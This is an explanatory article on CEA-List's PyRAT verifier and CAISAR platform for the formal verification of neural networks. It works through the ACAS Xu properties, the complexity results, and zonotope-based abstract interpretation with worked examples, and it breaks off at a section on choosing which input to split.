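# PyRAT and CAISAR: CEA-List's tools for the formal verification of neural networks

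## Formal verification of neural networks and CEA-List's two tools

PyRAT and CAISAR are programs for the formal verification of neural networks from CEA-List, an institute for software and digital systems within the French atomic energy commission (CEA). Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers, whereas testing tries only some of those inputs. PyRAT is a verifier that takes a trained network and a requirement, and tries either to prove that the network meets the requirement or to find an input that breaks it. CAISAR is a platform for writing requirements in a richer language and sending them to PyRAT or other verifiers.

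### What a network computes

A feedforward network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the values of the layer before it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function, the activation function, to each result. Much of the verification literature deals with one activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early and influential paper on verifying such networks, write the values of layer i as

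V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i),

where W_i holds the weights and B_i the biases. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Training chooses the weights and biases, and afterwards they stay put, so what remains is an ordinary mathematical function N.

A toy network in the same paper has one input x and two hidden nodes, and its output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. The proof considers x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately. In each case, one term is zero and the other gives x. Testing the network on a thousand values of x would make the claim look likely but leave infinitely many others unchecked. Verifiers use similar reasoning by cases on networks that nobody could analyze by hand.

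### ACAS Xu and its first property

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. As an experiment, its developers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs:

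- the distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder", in feet
- the angle at which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Each of the five outputs is the score for one advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, which is easy to forget when reading the properties.

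Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that such simulation is not enough for the networks, because the inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between any two simulated points. They instead wrote ten properties to prove. Property 1 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft. The intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The two angles may take any value. Under these conditions, the score for clear of conflict must be at most 1500.

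This requirement only rules out a very bad score for "clear of conflict", the advisory to continue as before, when continuing is harmless. Another advisory can still score better.

Most properties in this field have the same shape. Let X be the set of inputs that the property covers, Y the set of acceptable outputs, and N(X) the set of all outputs that the network produces on X. In the notation of Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, the property holds if and only if

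N(X) ⊆ Y.

For property 1, X is a five-dimensional box and Y is the set of all lists of five scores in which the clear-of-conflict score is at most 1500. A single input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample and refutes the property.

A counterexample proves that a network and a property disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Property 8 covers cases with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", and it allows the network to answer only "weak left" or "clear of conflict". The verifier found an input that violated this property, and on that input the network also departed from the original lookup table, so the researchers blamed the network and planned to retrain it. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks it covers, but the researchers judged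 the networks' behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even for a distant intruder.

### Local robustness

ACAS Xu is convenient because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can say in numbers what "distant" means. Nobody can do the same for "there is a pedestrian in this image". Researchers therefore settle for a local requirement on images. They take one image x₀, allow every pixel to change by at most a small amount ε, and demand that the classifier's answer stay the same:

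for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, argmax_i N(x′)_i = argmax_i N(x₀)_i.

Here ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. This property, local robustness, also fits the general form, with X as the small box around x₀ and Y as the set of outputs that give the original class the highest score.

A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and it can succeed even if the classifier's original answer is wrong. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field for concentrating on local robustness at the expense of richer properties, but acknowledges that researchers do so because a full description of correct behaviour is often impossible to write for images and text.

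### Why exact checking is hard

A ReLU has two linear pieces. If one knew which piece applied for every ReLU in a network, the network would reduce to a linear function, and a standard linear-programming solver could check the property quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of pieces. A single ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

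Katz and colleagues showed that the difficulty does not come from a clumsy method. Finding a counterexample, when the property consists of linear constraints on inputs and outputs, is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, since one only has to run the network on it. But a method that found counterexamples quickly in all cases would also solve quickly a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof starts from one of these, 3-SAT: given a list of clauses, each made of three true-or-false statements, choose truth values so that every clause contains at least one true statement. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

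1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of the three q's is 1, and 0 if all are 0. So a network can evaluate every clause with one ReLU each and add up the results. Asking whether its output can ever equal the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the 3-SAT problem has a solution. (A few more ReLUs force the continuous inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.)

Later work found that the problem is still hard for simpler networks. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied a bound missing from an earlier argument and showed that the problem stays NP-hard when ReLU is the only activation function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves a version of that result using the identity from the toy network above, v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), which lets a pair of ReLUs replace any node that passes a value v along unchanged. The complementary question,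 whether a property holds for every input, is coNP-complete, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves this even for ReLU networks only four nodes wide.

These are worst-case results, and verification is somewhat easier in practice. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, proved property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on the other four. The deepest chain of nested case distinctions averaged 47, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network, so most ReLUs needed no case distinction along a given chain.

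### Ways of attacking the problem

Three families of methods dominate. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, such as Reluplex, treat the network and the negated property as one logical formula about numbers and search for values that satisfy it, splitting into cases when necessary. Mixed-integer programming encodes the on-or-off state of each ReLU as a variable that is either 0 or 1, and passes the resulting constraints to an optimiser. Abstract interpretation encloses X in a simply shaped set and pushes that set through the network layer by layer, so the final set is guaranteed to contain all of N(X).

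Lemesle and colleagues describe the first two families as computationally intensive. PyRAT uses the third, with zonotopes (a kind of symmetric many-sided shape) as its main enclosing sets. This approach is less precise. If the final enclosure lies inside Y, the property holds, but if part of it lies outside Y, the analysis is inconclusive because that part may contain no real output of the network.

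A verifier is *sound* (the PyRAT paper says "correct") if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if it would settle every property given unlimited time. A single pass of abstract interpretation can be sound but is not complete, because it sometimes has to answer "unknown". Soundness matters more to somebody certifying an aircraft, because a false proof could let a dangerous network through, while an "unknown" causes delay.

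### The institute and its tools

CEA-List worked on verifying older kinds of critical software before it turned to neural networks. Its *Verification of neural networks* gives railways and nuclear power plants as examples of where such software runs. The institute co-develops Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, and François Bobot, a member of the CAISAR team, is one of Why3's original authors. Why3 is a platform for proving programs correct.

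The natural first approach was to convert a neural network into a C program and analyse it with an existing tool, Frama-C. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), in *CAISAR*, report trying this with EVA, a Frama-C component that works by abstract interpretation. Producing C code that EVA could handle was difficult, and the approach did not scale even on simple properties. A naive Python program specialised in neural networks soon overtook it. The researchers attribute this to the different structure of neural networks and typical C programs. A typical C program has loops, branches and memory to manage, while a feedforward network has none of these, only enormous matrix calculations.

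CEA has been developing PyRAT (Python Reachability Assessment Tool) since 2019, partly because its researchers had trouble connecting existing verifiers to their own networks, according to the tool's website. Augustin Lemesle, Julien Lehmann and Tristan Le Gall wrote the main paper on it. By 2026 the team also included Sasha Cuau and Serge Durand, and Lehmann was at the software company OCamlPro, according to that year's report on the field's annual contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026).

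CAISAR stands for Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Safety and Robustness. Its developers first released it publicly on 13 July 2022 and presented it at a workshop in Vienna later that month. The latest version listed in CAISAR (2025) is 5.0, released on 19 December 2025. Michele Alberti, Bobot and Julien Girard-Satabin have been on the team since the beginning. Some people have worked on both CAISAR and PyRAT. Lemesle co-authored the first CAISAR paper, and Zakaria Chihani, who has worked on CAISAR throughout, was also on the PyRAT team listed in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023).

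PyRAT does the mathematics of a single proof attempt. CAISAR leaves that work to outside verifiers, nine of them in the 2025 account by Alberti and colleagues. It takes a requirement written in WhyML, the language of Why3, translates it into queries that those verifiers can handle, and collects the results. PyRAT has been one of the verifiers since CAISAR's first version. Each tool also works without the other, and both have industrial users, including the car maker Renault.

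PyRAT is closed source, under a CEA licence, with a free academic licence for research. CAISAR is open source, and *AI robustness and safety characterization software* from CEA-List gives its licence as LGPLv2, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. Outsiders can therefore inspect how CAISAR translates a requirement, but they have no public source code for checking how PyRAT reaches a verdict. The difference in licences also means that CAISAR has to be useful to people without PyRAT, and the ACAS Xu tutorial in its manual uses two open-source verifiers, Marabou and nnenum.

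### The two kinds of file

A verifier usually needs two files, one for the network and one for the property. The network comes as an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file, which common training frameworks such as PyTorch can export. The file contains the network's weights and describes the network as a graph, where each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and the edges show which results feed into which operations. Alberti and colleagues counted 193 ONNX operations in 2025, and verifiers generally support only some of them.

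The property is written in a plain-text VNN-LIB file. In version 1.0 of the format, this file lists constraints on the network's inputs, whose names start with X, and its outputs, whose names start with Y. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the network is deliberately kept out of this file so that the verifier can work on the same network file that the engineers will deploy.

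In the competition, a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so it negates the property's output constraint. For property 1, the file would bound the five inputs and require the clear-of-conflict score to be *above* the threshold. The property holds if no input satisfies all these constraints.

The numbers look unfamiliar too, because the ACAS Xu networks use rescaled values. In CAISAR's tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, the condition on distance becomes a range from 0.6 to about 0.68, and the threshold of 1500 becomes roughly 3.99. Neither file includes the conversion from feet to these figures.

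Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB appeared in 2026. Its files begin by declaring each network, with the type and dimensions of its inputs and outputs. A property may now involve several networks, which version 1.0 could not express. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 file. One of those benchmarks was still ACAS Xu, with the same 45 networks and ten properties.

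## How PyRAT encloses a network's possible outputs

PyRAT starts with the box of permitted inputs, propagates it through the network layer by layer, and compares the resulting set with the acceptable outputs.

The theory behind this is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs. One first chooses an abstract domain, a family of sets that a computer can describe with a manageable list of numbers. Each layer f then needs a counterpart f♯ that works on these descriptions. If γ(z) is the set of points that a description z stands for, the counterpart is safe when

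f(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(f♯(z)) for every z.

So f♯ may add points that the real layer never produces, but it must keep every point that the layer does produce. In *PaRoT*, a framework for training robust networks, Ayers, Eiras and colleagues (2020) state this condition and point out that safe counterparts compose. If the set after layer one contains every real value, then applying the second counterpart to it gives a set that contains every real value after layer two, and so on to the end. One proof per type of layer is therefore enough for every network built from those layers. However, the extra points are also passed from layer to layer, and later layers add more.

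How many superfluous points there are depends on the domain. A network with two inputs is enough to show the differences:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

The true range of y is [0, 2]. It cannot be negative because it is a sum of ReLUs. If both ReLUs are active, y = 2x₁, and if only one is active, y is either x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. All three expressions are at most 2.

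### Boxes

The simplest domain stores a lower and an upper bound for each value. Interval arithmetic says what to do with them:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- −[a, b] = [−b, −a]
- λ[a, b] = [λa, λb] if λ ≥ 0, and [λb, λa] if λ < 0
- f([a, b]) = [f(a), f(b)] for any increasing function f, such as ReLU

For a whole layer, PyRAT separates the weight matrix W into its positive entries W⁺ and negative entries W⁻. If l and u are the lists of lower and upper bounds on the layer's inputs, the new lower bounds are W⁺l + W⁻u and the new upper bounds are W⁺u + W⁻l, with the biases added to both. Lemesle and colleagues say this takes only about two operations for each operation of the network, one per bound.

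In the two-input network, both sums lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLUs lie in [0, 2] and interval arithmetic bounds y by [0, 4]. In fact, y never exceeds 2. The first ReLU reaches 2 only when x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the second only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once. The bound is too wide because a box does not record that the two ReLUs depend on the same inputs. For the same reason, interval arithmetic evaluates x − x to [−2, 2] when x lies in [−1, 1], although x − x is always 0.

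These losses accumulate from layer to layer. Lemesle's course slides, *Validation et certification (5/6)* (2023), use the example of a small network with no activation functions and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie in [0, 1]. After two hidden layers of two nodes each, boxes give an output interval of [−4.5, 6]. If every node is instead written as a formula in x₁ and x₂, nearly all the terms cancel and the output is 1.5x₂, which lies in [0, 1.5]. Boxes therefore can't prove that the output is never negative, even though this is true.

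### Zonotopes

Zonotopes preserve such formulas. Each value is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols,

xᵢ = βᵢ + αᵢ₁ε₁ + … + αᵢₘεₘ, where every εⱼ ranges over [−1, 1].

The weights α are called generators. All the values in a layer share the same symbols, so when two values both depend on ε₁, subtracting one from the other subtracts their weights for ε₁, and x − x is exactly 0.

To begin an analysis, PyRAT gives each input its own symbol, so an input in [l, u] becomes (u + l)/2 + ((u − l)/2)ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases c then maps the whole description to

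W(αε + β) + c = (Wα)ε + (Wβ + c),

which is another zonotope, with no superfluous points added. Convolutions are linear as well, so they are also exact. Reading off bounds is easy too. A value is largest when each symbol takes the sign of its weight and smallest when each takes the opposite sign, so the range of xᵢ is

βᵢ ± (|αᵢ₁| + … + |αᵢₘ|).

General polyhedra can fit more tightly, but computing each bound then requires solving a linear program (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a 2021 textbook).

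Zonotopes have flat faces and are always symmetric about their centre, so many sets have no smallest zonotope around them. A disc, for example, has a smallest box around it but no smallest zonotope. When PyRAT has no better method, it puts a box around the set and turns the box into a zonotope. This loses no precision at the start of a typical analysis, because the permitted inputs already form a box.

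In the two-input network, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so the ReLUs receive ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₁ − ε₂. The possible pairs of these values form a square standing on one corner, with area 8. The box for the same pairs has area 16 and includes the impossible point (2, 2).

### The enclosure of a ReLU

A ReLU bends at zero, and a zonotope cannot reproduce that bend. This doesn't matter if the input range [l, u] lies entirely on one side of zero, because the output is then either the input itself or 0. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and PyRAT uses an enclosure from *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the DeepZ verifier.

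Suppose a straight line ax, with a slope between 0 and 1, stands in for the ReLU. The error is ReLU(x) − ax. To the left of zero the error is −ax, which falls from −al at the left end to 0. To the right it is (1 − a)x, which rises from 0 to (1 − a)u. So the ReLU never goes below the line, and it exceeds the line by at most the larger of −al and (1 − a)u. A steeper line increases the first of these and decreases the second. The worst error is therefore smallest where they are equal:

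−al = (1 − a)u, so a = u/(u − l).

At this slope the worst error is b = −ul/(u − l). The output lies between ax and ax + b, and one new noise symbol covers the gap:

y = ax + b/2 + (b/2)ε_new.

The term ax still contains all the old symbols, so the output stays linked to the inputs. Singh and colleagues get the same slope by minimising the area of the parallelogram that the enclosure forms on a plot of output against input.

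That area is |l|u, always less than the corresponding box's area of u(u − l). But the parallelogram extends outside the box because its lower edge drops below zero on the left, so it includes negative outputs that no ReLU can produce. The tightest convex shape is a triangle with half the parallelogram's area. The triangle is not a zonotope, but PyRAT can recover it with constrained zonotopes, which add inequalities to the noise symbols and need more computation.

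Both ReLUs in the two-input network have l = −2 and u = 2, which gives a = 1/2 and b = 1. Their outputs are

½(ε₁ + ε₂) + ½ + ½ε₃ and ½(ε₁ − ε₂) + ½ + ½ε₄,

and adding them gives

y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄.

The x₂ terms cancel. The weights add up to 2, so y lies in [−1, 3]. This upper bound is tighter than the 4 from boxes, but the lower bound is looser.

### Running both domains at once

Each enclosure contains all the actual outputs, so their intersection does too. For example, intersecting [0, 4] with [−1, 3] gives [0, 3]. PyRAT runs the box domain alongside the others by default because it needs little computation and because the box bounds of a ReLU are exact for a given input range.

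Intersections also help in the middle of a network. If y went into another ReLU, that ReLU would look unstable with the range [−1, 3] and would need another enclosure and another noise symbol. With [0, 3], it is stable and passes y on unchanged.

The bound of 3 is still too high. In the zonotope, y = 3 requires x₁ = 1 and both ReLUs at the upper edges of their parallelograms. An actual ReLU touches that edge only at the ends of its input range, here −2 and 2. When x₁ = 1, the two ReLU inputs add up to 2, so they cannot both be at an end. The zonotope still includes y = 3 because ε₃ and ε₄ vary independently in it.

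The excess is smaller when the input box is smaller. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) trace the same network with both inputs in [0, 1]. Here x₁ + x₂ cannot be negative, so only the second ReLU is unstable. They obtain [0, 3], but they give the new symbol twice the necessary weight. The enclosure derived above yields [0, 2.5], and the true range is still [0, 2].

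### Sigmoids and rounding

The sigmoid S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It is curved everywhere, so every sigmoid requires a new noise symbol unless its input is a single fixed number. PyRAT uses the slope of the chord between the two ends of the curve,

a = (S(u) − S(l))/(u − l).

As with the ReLU, what remains is the error g(x) = S(x) − ax. If g_min and g_max are its smallest and largest values on [l, u], the enclosure is the line ax shifted to the midpoint of the errors, with a new symbol for half their spread:

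y = ax + (g_max + g_min)/2 + ((g_max − g_min)/2)ε_new.

(The formula printed in the PyRAT paper gives the new symbol one weight in the sum and a different one in the vector notation, which must be a misprint.)

The error can switch between rising and falling only where the sigmoid's slope equals a. Ayers and colleagues find these points by setting Y = e⁻ˣ, which gives the quadratic equation aY² + (2a − 1)Y + a = 0. Its two solutions correspond to points t and −t, where the error reaches its maximum and minimum respectively. If one of these points falls outside the interval, the corresponding maximum or minimum is at an end of the interval.

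For inputs in [−2, 2], the slope is about 0.190 and t is about 1.07. The error runs from 0.459 to 0.541, so y = 0.190x + 0.5 + 0.041ε_new. This gives an output range of [0.078, 0.922], slightly wider than the true range of [0.119, 0.881].

For the sigmoid, DeepZ instead uses the slope of the curve at whichever end is flatter, which keeps the output range exact. But in this example, the weight of the new symbol rises to 0.171, about four times its weight with the chord, and the output is expressed correspondingly less precisely in terms of the input. The chord seems the better choice for PyRAT, since the box domain already gives the exact range of a sigmoid.

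Some networks also round their values. Engineers often "quantise" a network for a small device, which means storing its numbers as 8-bit integers, and a network of that kind converts between decimals and integers as it runs. If every value in [l, u] rounds to the same integer, the output is that integer. Otherwise, rounding to the nearest integer moves a number by at most one half, so

y = x + ½ε_new

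is a safe enclosure. Rounding down needs x − ½ + ½ε_new and rounding up needs x + ½ + ½ε_new. The weight of one half does not shrink with the interval. Even a range as narrow as [0.49, 0.51] contains the jump from 0 to 1, so it still costs the full ½, whereas the noise from an unstable ReLU fades as its input range narrows.

### Keeping the number of symbols down

Every unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol, and each operation on a zonotope takes time at least proportional to the number of symbols multiplied by the number of values in the layer. DeepZ therefore slowed down when Singh and colleagues allowed larger changes to the images, because more ReLUs became unstable. It could still handle a network for handwritten digits with 88,500 hidden units, where it proved 97% of the local robustness properties with ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. However, they had trained that network with a method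 designed to make such proofs easier, and the proportion would probably be much lower on an ordinary network.

PyRAT can limit the computation required by merging symbols once their number exceeds a set maximum. In the result for the two-input network, it can replace ½ε₃ + ½ε₄ with one symbol ε₅ of weight 1. The range of y stays at [−1, 3], but any later step that relied on the old symbols becomes less precise. Without the merger, if the next layer subtracted the first ReLU's output from y, the ½ε₃ in both would cancel and the result would lie in [−1, 2]. After the merger, PyRAT treats ε₅ and ε₃ as independent, so the same subtraction gives [−2, 3].

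A merged symbol must also be used in only one value. If one value depends on ε₃ and another on ε₄, replacing both symbols with a shared ε₅ would force the values to vary together, which would exclude outputs the network can produce. PaRoT has a domain built around this restriction, in which each value has one error term of its own alongside the shared symbols. Heuristics determine which symbols to merge, and PyRAT's users can tune this choice for their network.

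### Rewriting the network first

Before the analysis, PyRAT reads the network into its own representation and simplifies it. It fuses each matrix multiplication with the addition that follows and drops redundant transpositions. It can also remove a final softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, when the property does not need it. For example, a property about which class scores highest does not need softmax, because softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

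*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021), a tool that adapts verification problems to different verifiers, had already used simplifications like these. It requires the simplified network to give the same output as the original on every input. For example, it folds batch normalisation, a fixed rescaling once training is over, into the convolution before it. PyRAT is a little more permissive, because only the answer to the property has to stay the same. Removing a softmax changes the output values but not which one is largest.

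One of PyRAT's rewrites makes the network longer. Suppose the property is y₀ ≤ y₁ and the analysis ends with

y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁.

In an example from Lemesle and colleagues, the property to prove is y₀ ≤ y₁. Taken separately, y₀ lies in [−7, 3] and y₁ in [−3, 3], and because these ranges overlap, they can't prove the property. But the difference y₀ − y₁ is 2ε₀ − 2, which lies in [−4, 0], so the property holds. PyRAT therefore appends a matrix multiplication that computes the difference and checks whether the new output is at most 0. Zonotopes handle that layer exactly. The layer wouldn't help with boxes, because interval subtraction gives [−10, 6].

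This directly helps in proving local robustness. Proving that a ten-class classifier keeps its answer requires bounding nine differences, each between another class's score and the original class's score. The individual scores can vary a lot over the permitted images as long as they vary together.

Cancellation can also help with properties that involve several networks. PyRAT's team added support for these properties in 2026, along with the rest of VNN-LIB 2.0, and Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT uses relational zonotope domains to handle them. Plain zonotopes are poorly suited to comparing two runs of a network, because each run introduces its own symbols for its unstable ReLUs, and these symbols do not cancel between runs. Athavale and colleagues address this by also tracking a zonotope that encloses the difference between the runs.

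PyRAT also rewrites max-pooling, a common operation in image networks that keeps only the largest value in each small block of pixels. A maximum of two numbers needs only one ReLU:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

The maximum of a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), because the ReLU gives a − b if a is larger and 0 otherwise. For a block of four pixels, PyRAT takes the maximum of each pair and then the maximum of the two results. *CAPM* (2024), which describes another verifier for image networks, uses the same identity but compares each pixel in turn with the largest so far.

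PyRAT's developers started from DNNV's formula, max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). The last two terms always add up to b. Computing b this way keeps the network a plain sequence of convolutions and ReLUs, without a side path for b, but the verifier has to enclose two extra ReLUs. If b lies in [−1, 1], each adds a noise symbol with weight ¼, so an exactly known b becomes b plus or minus ½. PyRAT's version sends b around the ReLU and adds it back afterwards, which avoids this loss of precision and makes the convolution a third smaller.

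### From the enclosure to a verdict

PyRAT first tries to refute the property by running the original network on random permitted inputs and on inputs from adversarial attacks, which search for changes that push the network towards a wrong answer. If an input violates the property, PyRAT returns it as a counterexample and stops. Otherwise it passes the input box through the layers. It stores the enclosures as NumPy or PyTorch arrays, so it can process each layer with a few large matrix operations, which a graphics processor can run for big networks.

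For the two-input network, the final enclosure is [0, 3]. If the property is y ≤ 3.5, the whole enclosure satisfies it and the verdict is "True". If the property is y ≥ 3.5, the whole enclosure violates it, so every permitted input is a counterexample and PyRAT can return any of them with the verdict "False". (In practice the first random input would already have settled the matter.)

The property y ≤ 2.5 is harder to verify. It is true, so the attacks find no counterexample, but the enclosure extends past 2.5 and therefore can't prove it. A single pass returns "Unknown". To settle the property, PyRAT has to split the problem into smaller cases until it reaches an answer or runs out of time and returns the fourth possible verdict, "Timeout".

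## How PyRAT refines an inconclusive analysis

The enclosure [0, 3] for the two-input network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is too loose to prove the true property y ≤ 2.5. PyRAT can tighten it by switching to a more precise domain, splitting the problem into smaller cases, or both.

### Constrained zonotopes

Constrained zonotopes replace the parallelogram around an unstable ReLU with the tighter triangle. They keep the zonotope's formula for the ReLU's output y in terms of its input x, and add two inequalities, y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, which cut off the surplus. Both x and y are weighted sums of noise symbols, so each inequality is a condition on the symbols:

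A_k1 ε₁ + … + A_km ε_m + b_k ≥ 0,

where k numbers the conditions. Because they restrict the symbols themselves, they apply to every value in the layer at once.

The conditions make bounds harder to compute, because they may rule out the combination of signs that gives an ordinary zonotope its smallest value. Finding the smallest permitted value is a linear programming problem. Lemesle and colleagues chose Lagrange multipliers over an off-the-shelf solver for PyRAT, because such solvers scale poorly to large networks and their rounding errors can make a bound slightly wrong.

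Suppose PyRAT needs a lower bound on β + Σ_j α_j ε_j. It picks a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0 for each condition, multiplies the left side of the condition by it, and subtracts the result:

β + Σ_j α_j ε_j ≥ β + Σ_j α_j ε_j − Σ_k λ_k (Σ_j A_kj ε_j + b_k).

Every permitted choice of symbols makes each bracket non-negative, so the subtraction can only lower the value. The right side is again a weighted sum of symbols, and the rule for ordinary zonotopes gives its minimum:

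β − Σ_k λ_k b_k − Σ_j |α_j − Σ_k λ_k A_kj|.

The argument holds for any non-negative multipliers, so any choice of them gives a valid lower bound. Setting them all to zero gives the ordinary zonotope's bound. PyRAT uses gradient ascent to look for better multipliers, changing them step by step in the direction that raises the bound. It can stop at any step and still have a valid bound. The best multipliers give the exact minimum over the constrained zonotope. For an upper bound, PyRAT can apply the same method to the negated value.

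In the two-input network, the zonotope formula y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄ gives a lower bound of −1. One condition on each ReLU is that its output is at least 0. With a multiplier of 1 for both of these conditions, PyRAT subtracts the two outputs from y. Since y is their sum, this leaves 0, so the lower bound is 0, which is the true minimum. With multipliers of ½, half of y is left and the bound is −½, which is valid but looser.

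The upper bound stays at 3, because the new conditions only cut the parallelogram from below. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, both ReLUs output 1, but the triangle allows each to reach 1.5. Constrained zonotopes can improve upper bounds in deeper networks, where a negative weight turns a lower bound in one layer into an upper bound in the next. But *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025), a thesis partly about PyRAT, describes an earlier result that every method built on the triangle has the same limit on its precision, however well it computes its bounds.

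### Hybrid zonotopes

A ReLU's graph consists of two segments, flat for negative inputs and sloped for positive ones. Hybrid zonotopes can represent both segments exactly. Besides ordinary noise symbols, they have binary ones, which can only be −1 or 1. Each choice of values for the binary symbols gives a constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope with n binary symbols is a union of 2ⁿ constrained zonotopes.

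*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci et al., 2023) constructs the ReLU from three copies of the same parallelogram. The first copy meets the second only along the flat segment and the third only along the sloped segment. A binary symbol chooses between the second and third copies. Each ReLU needs four continuous symbols, one binary symbol and three equations, one of which connects it to the previous layer. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs therefore needs 1,200 continuous symbols, 300 binary symbols and 900 equations.

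The description grows only in proportion to the network, even though it can represent 2³⁰⁰ pieces. Computing a bound from it is still hard, because PyRAT needs a mixed-integer solver to do so. Such solvers usually split on the binary variables, so they may have to search an exponential number of cases. The two-input network has only four combinations of binary symbols, so a solver would quickly find the exact range [0, 2]. Lemesle and colleagues say that hybrid zonotopes work only on small networks for now.

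An exact description can be reused because it covers every input within a chosen range, so checking a new property requires only a new restriction on the inputs. An ordinary zonotope analysis has to start again for each new property, because the enclosure of each ReLU depends on that ReLU's input range. Ortiz and colleagues reuse an exact description in this way in a robustness study of a handwritten digit classifier.

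*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) describes a compromise for larger networks, where encoding every ReLU exactly is too slow and using only linear constraints is too imprecise. Its verifier encodes a limited number of ReLUs exactly, with binary variables, and uses looser linear constraints for the rest.

### Splitting the inputs

Branch and bound keeps the fast, imprecise analysis but applies it to smaller problems. For splits on the inputs, PyRAT keeps a list of boxes, which at first contains only the full input box, and repeats these steps:

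1. Take a box off the list and analyse it.
2. If the property is false on that box, stop and return "False".
3. If the property is true on that box, discard the box.
4. If the result is "Unknown", choose one input, cut its interval into k equal parts, and add the resulting boxes to the list.

When the list is empty, the property is true on every part of the original box and PyRAT returns "True".

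For y ≤ 2.5, PyRAT needs five analyses if it always halves the interval of x₁ and leaves x₂ in [−1, 1]:

| Range of x₁ | Range of each ReLU's input | Slope of the enclosure | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | 1/2 | 3 | Unknown |
| [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | 1/3 | 4/3 | True |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | 2/3 | 8/3 | Unknown |
| [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1.5] | 0.6 | 1.8 | True |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | 0.8 | 2.4 | True |

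In the last row, for example, the slope is 2/2.5 = 0.8 and the worst error of each enclosure is 0.5 × 2/2.5 = 0.4. Adding the two ReLUs gives y = 1.6x₁ + 0.4 + 0.2ε₃ + 0.2ε₄, which is at most 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4. Both ReLUs are unstable in every row, so the splits help here only by tightening their enclosures.

Splitting x₂ first would have been worse. Each half would have had an upper bound of 8/3, so PyRAT would have had to split both again, for a total of seven analyses. The difference is much larger on real networks. Durand cites earlier work in which proving ACAS Xu property 9 required dividing the inputs into 6,300 regions.

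### Choosing an input with ReCIPH

The simplest rule is to split the input with the widest interval. In the two-input network, the intervals for x₁ and x₂ have the same width, so this rule doesn't determine which input to split. It also uses no information about the network.

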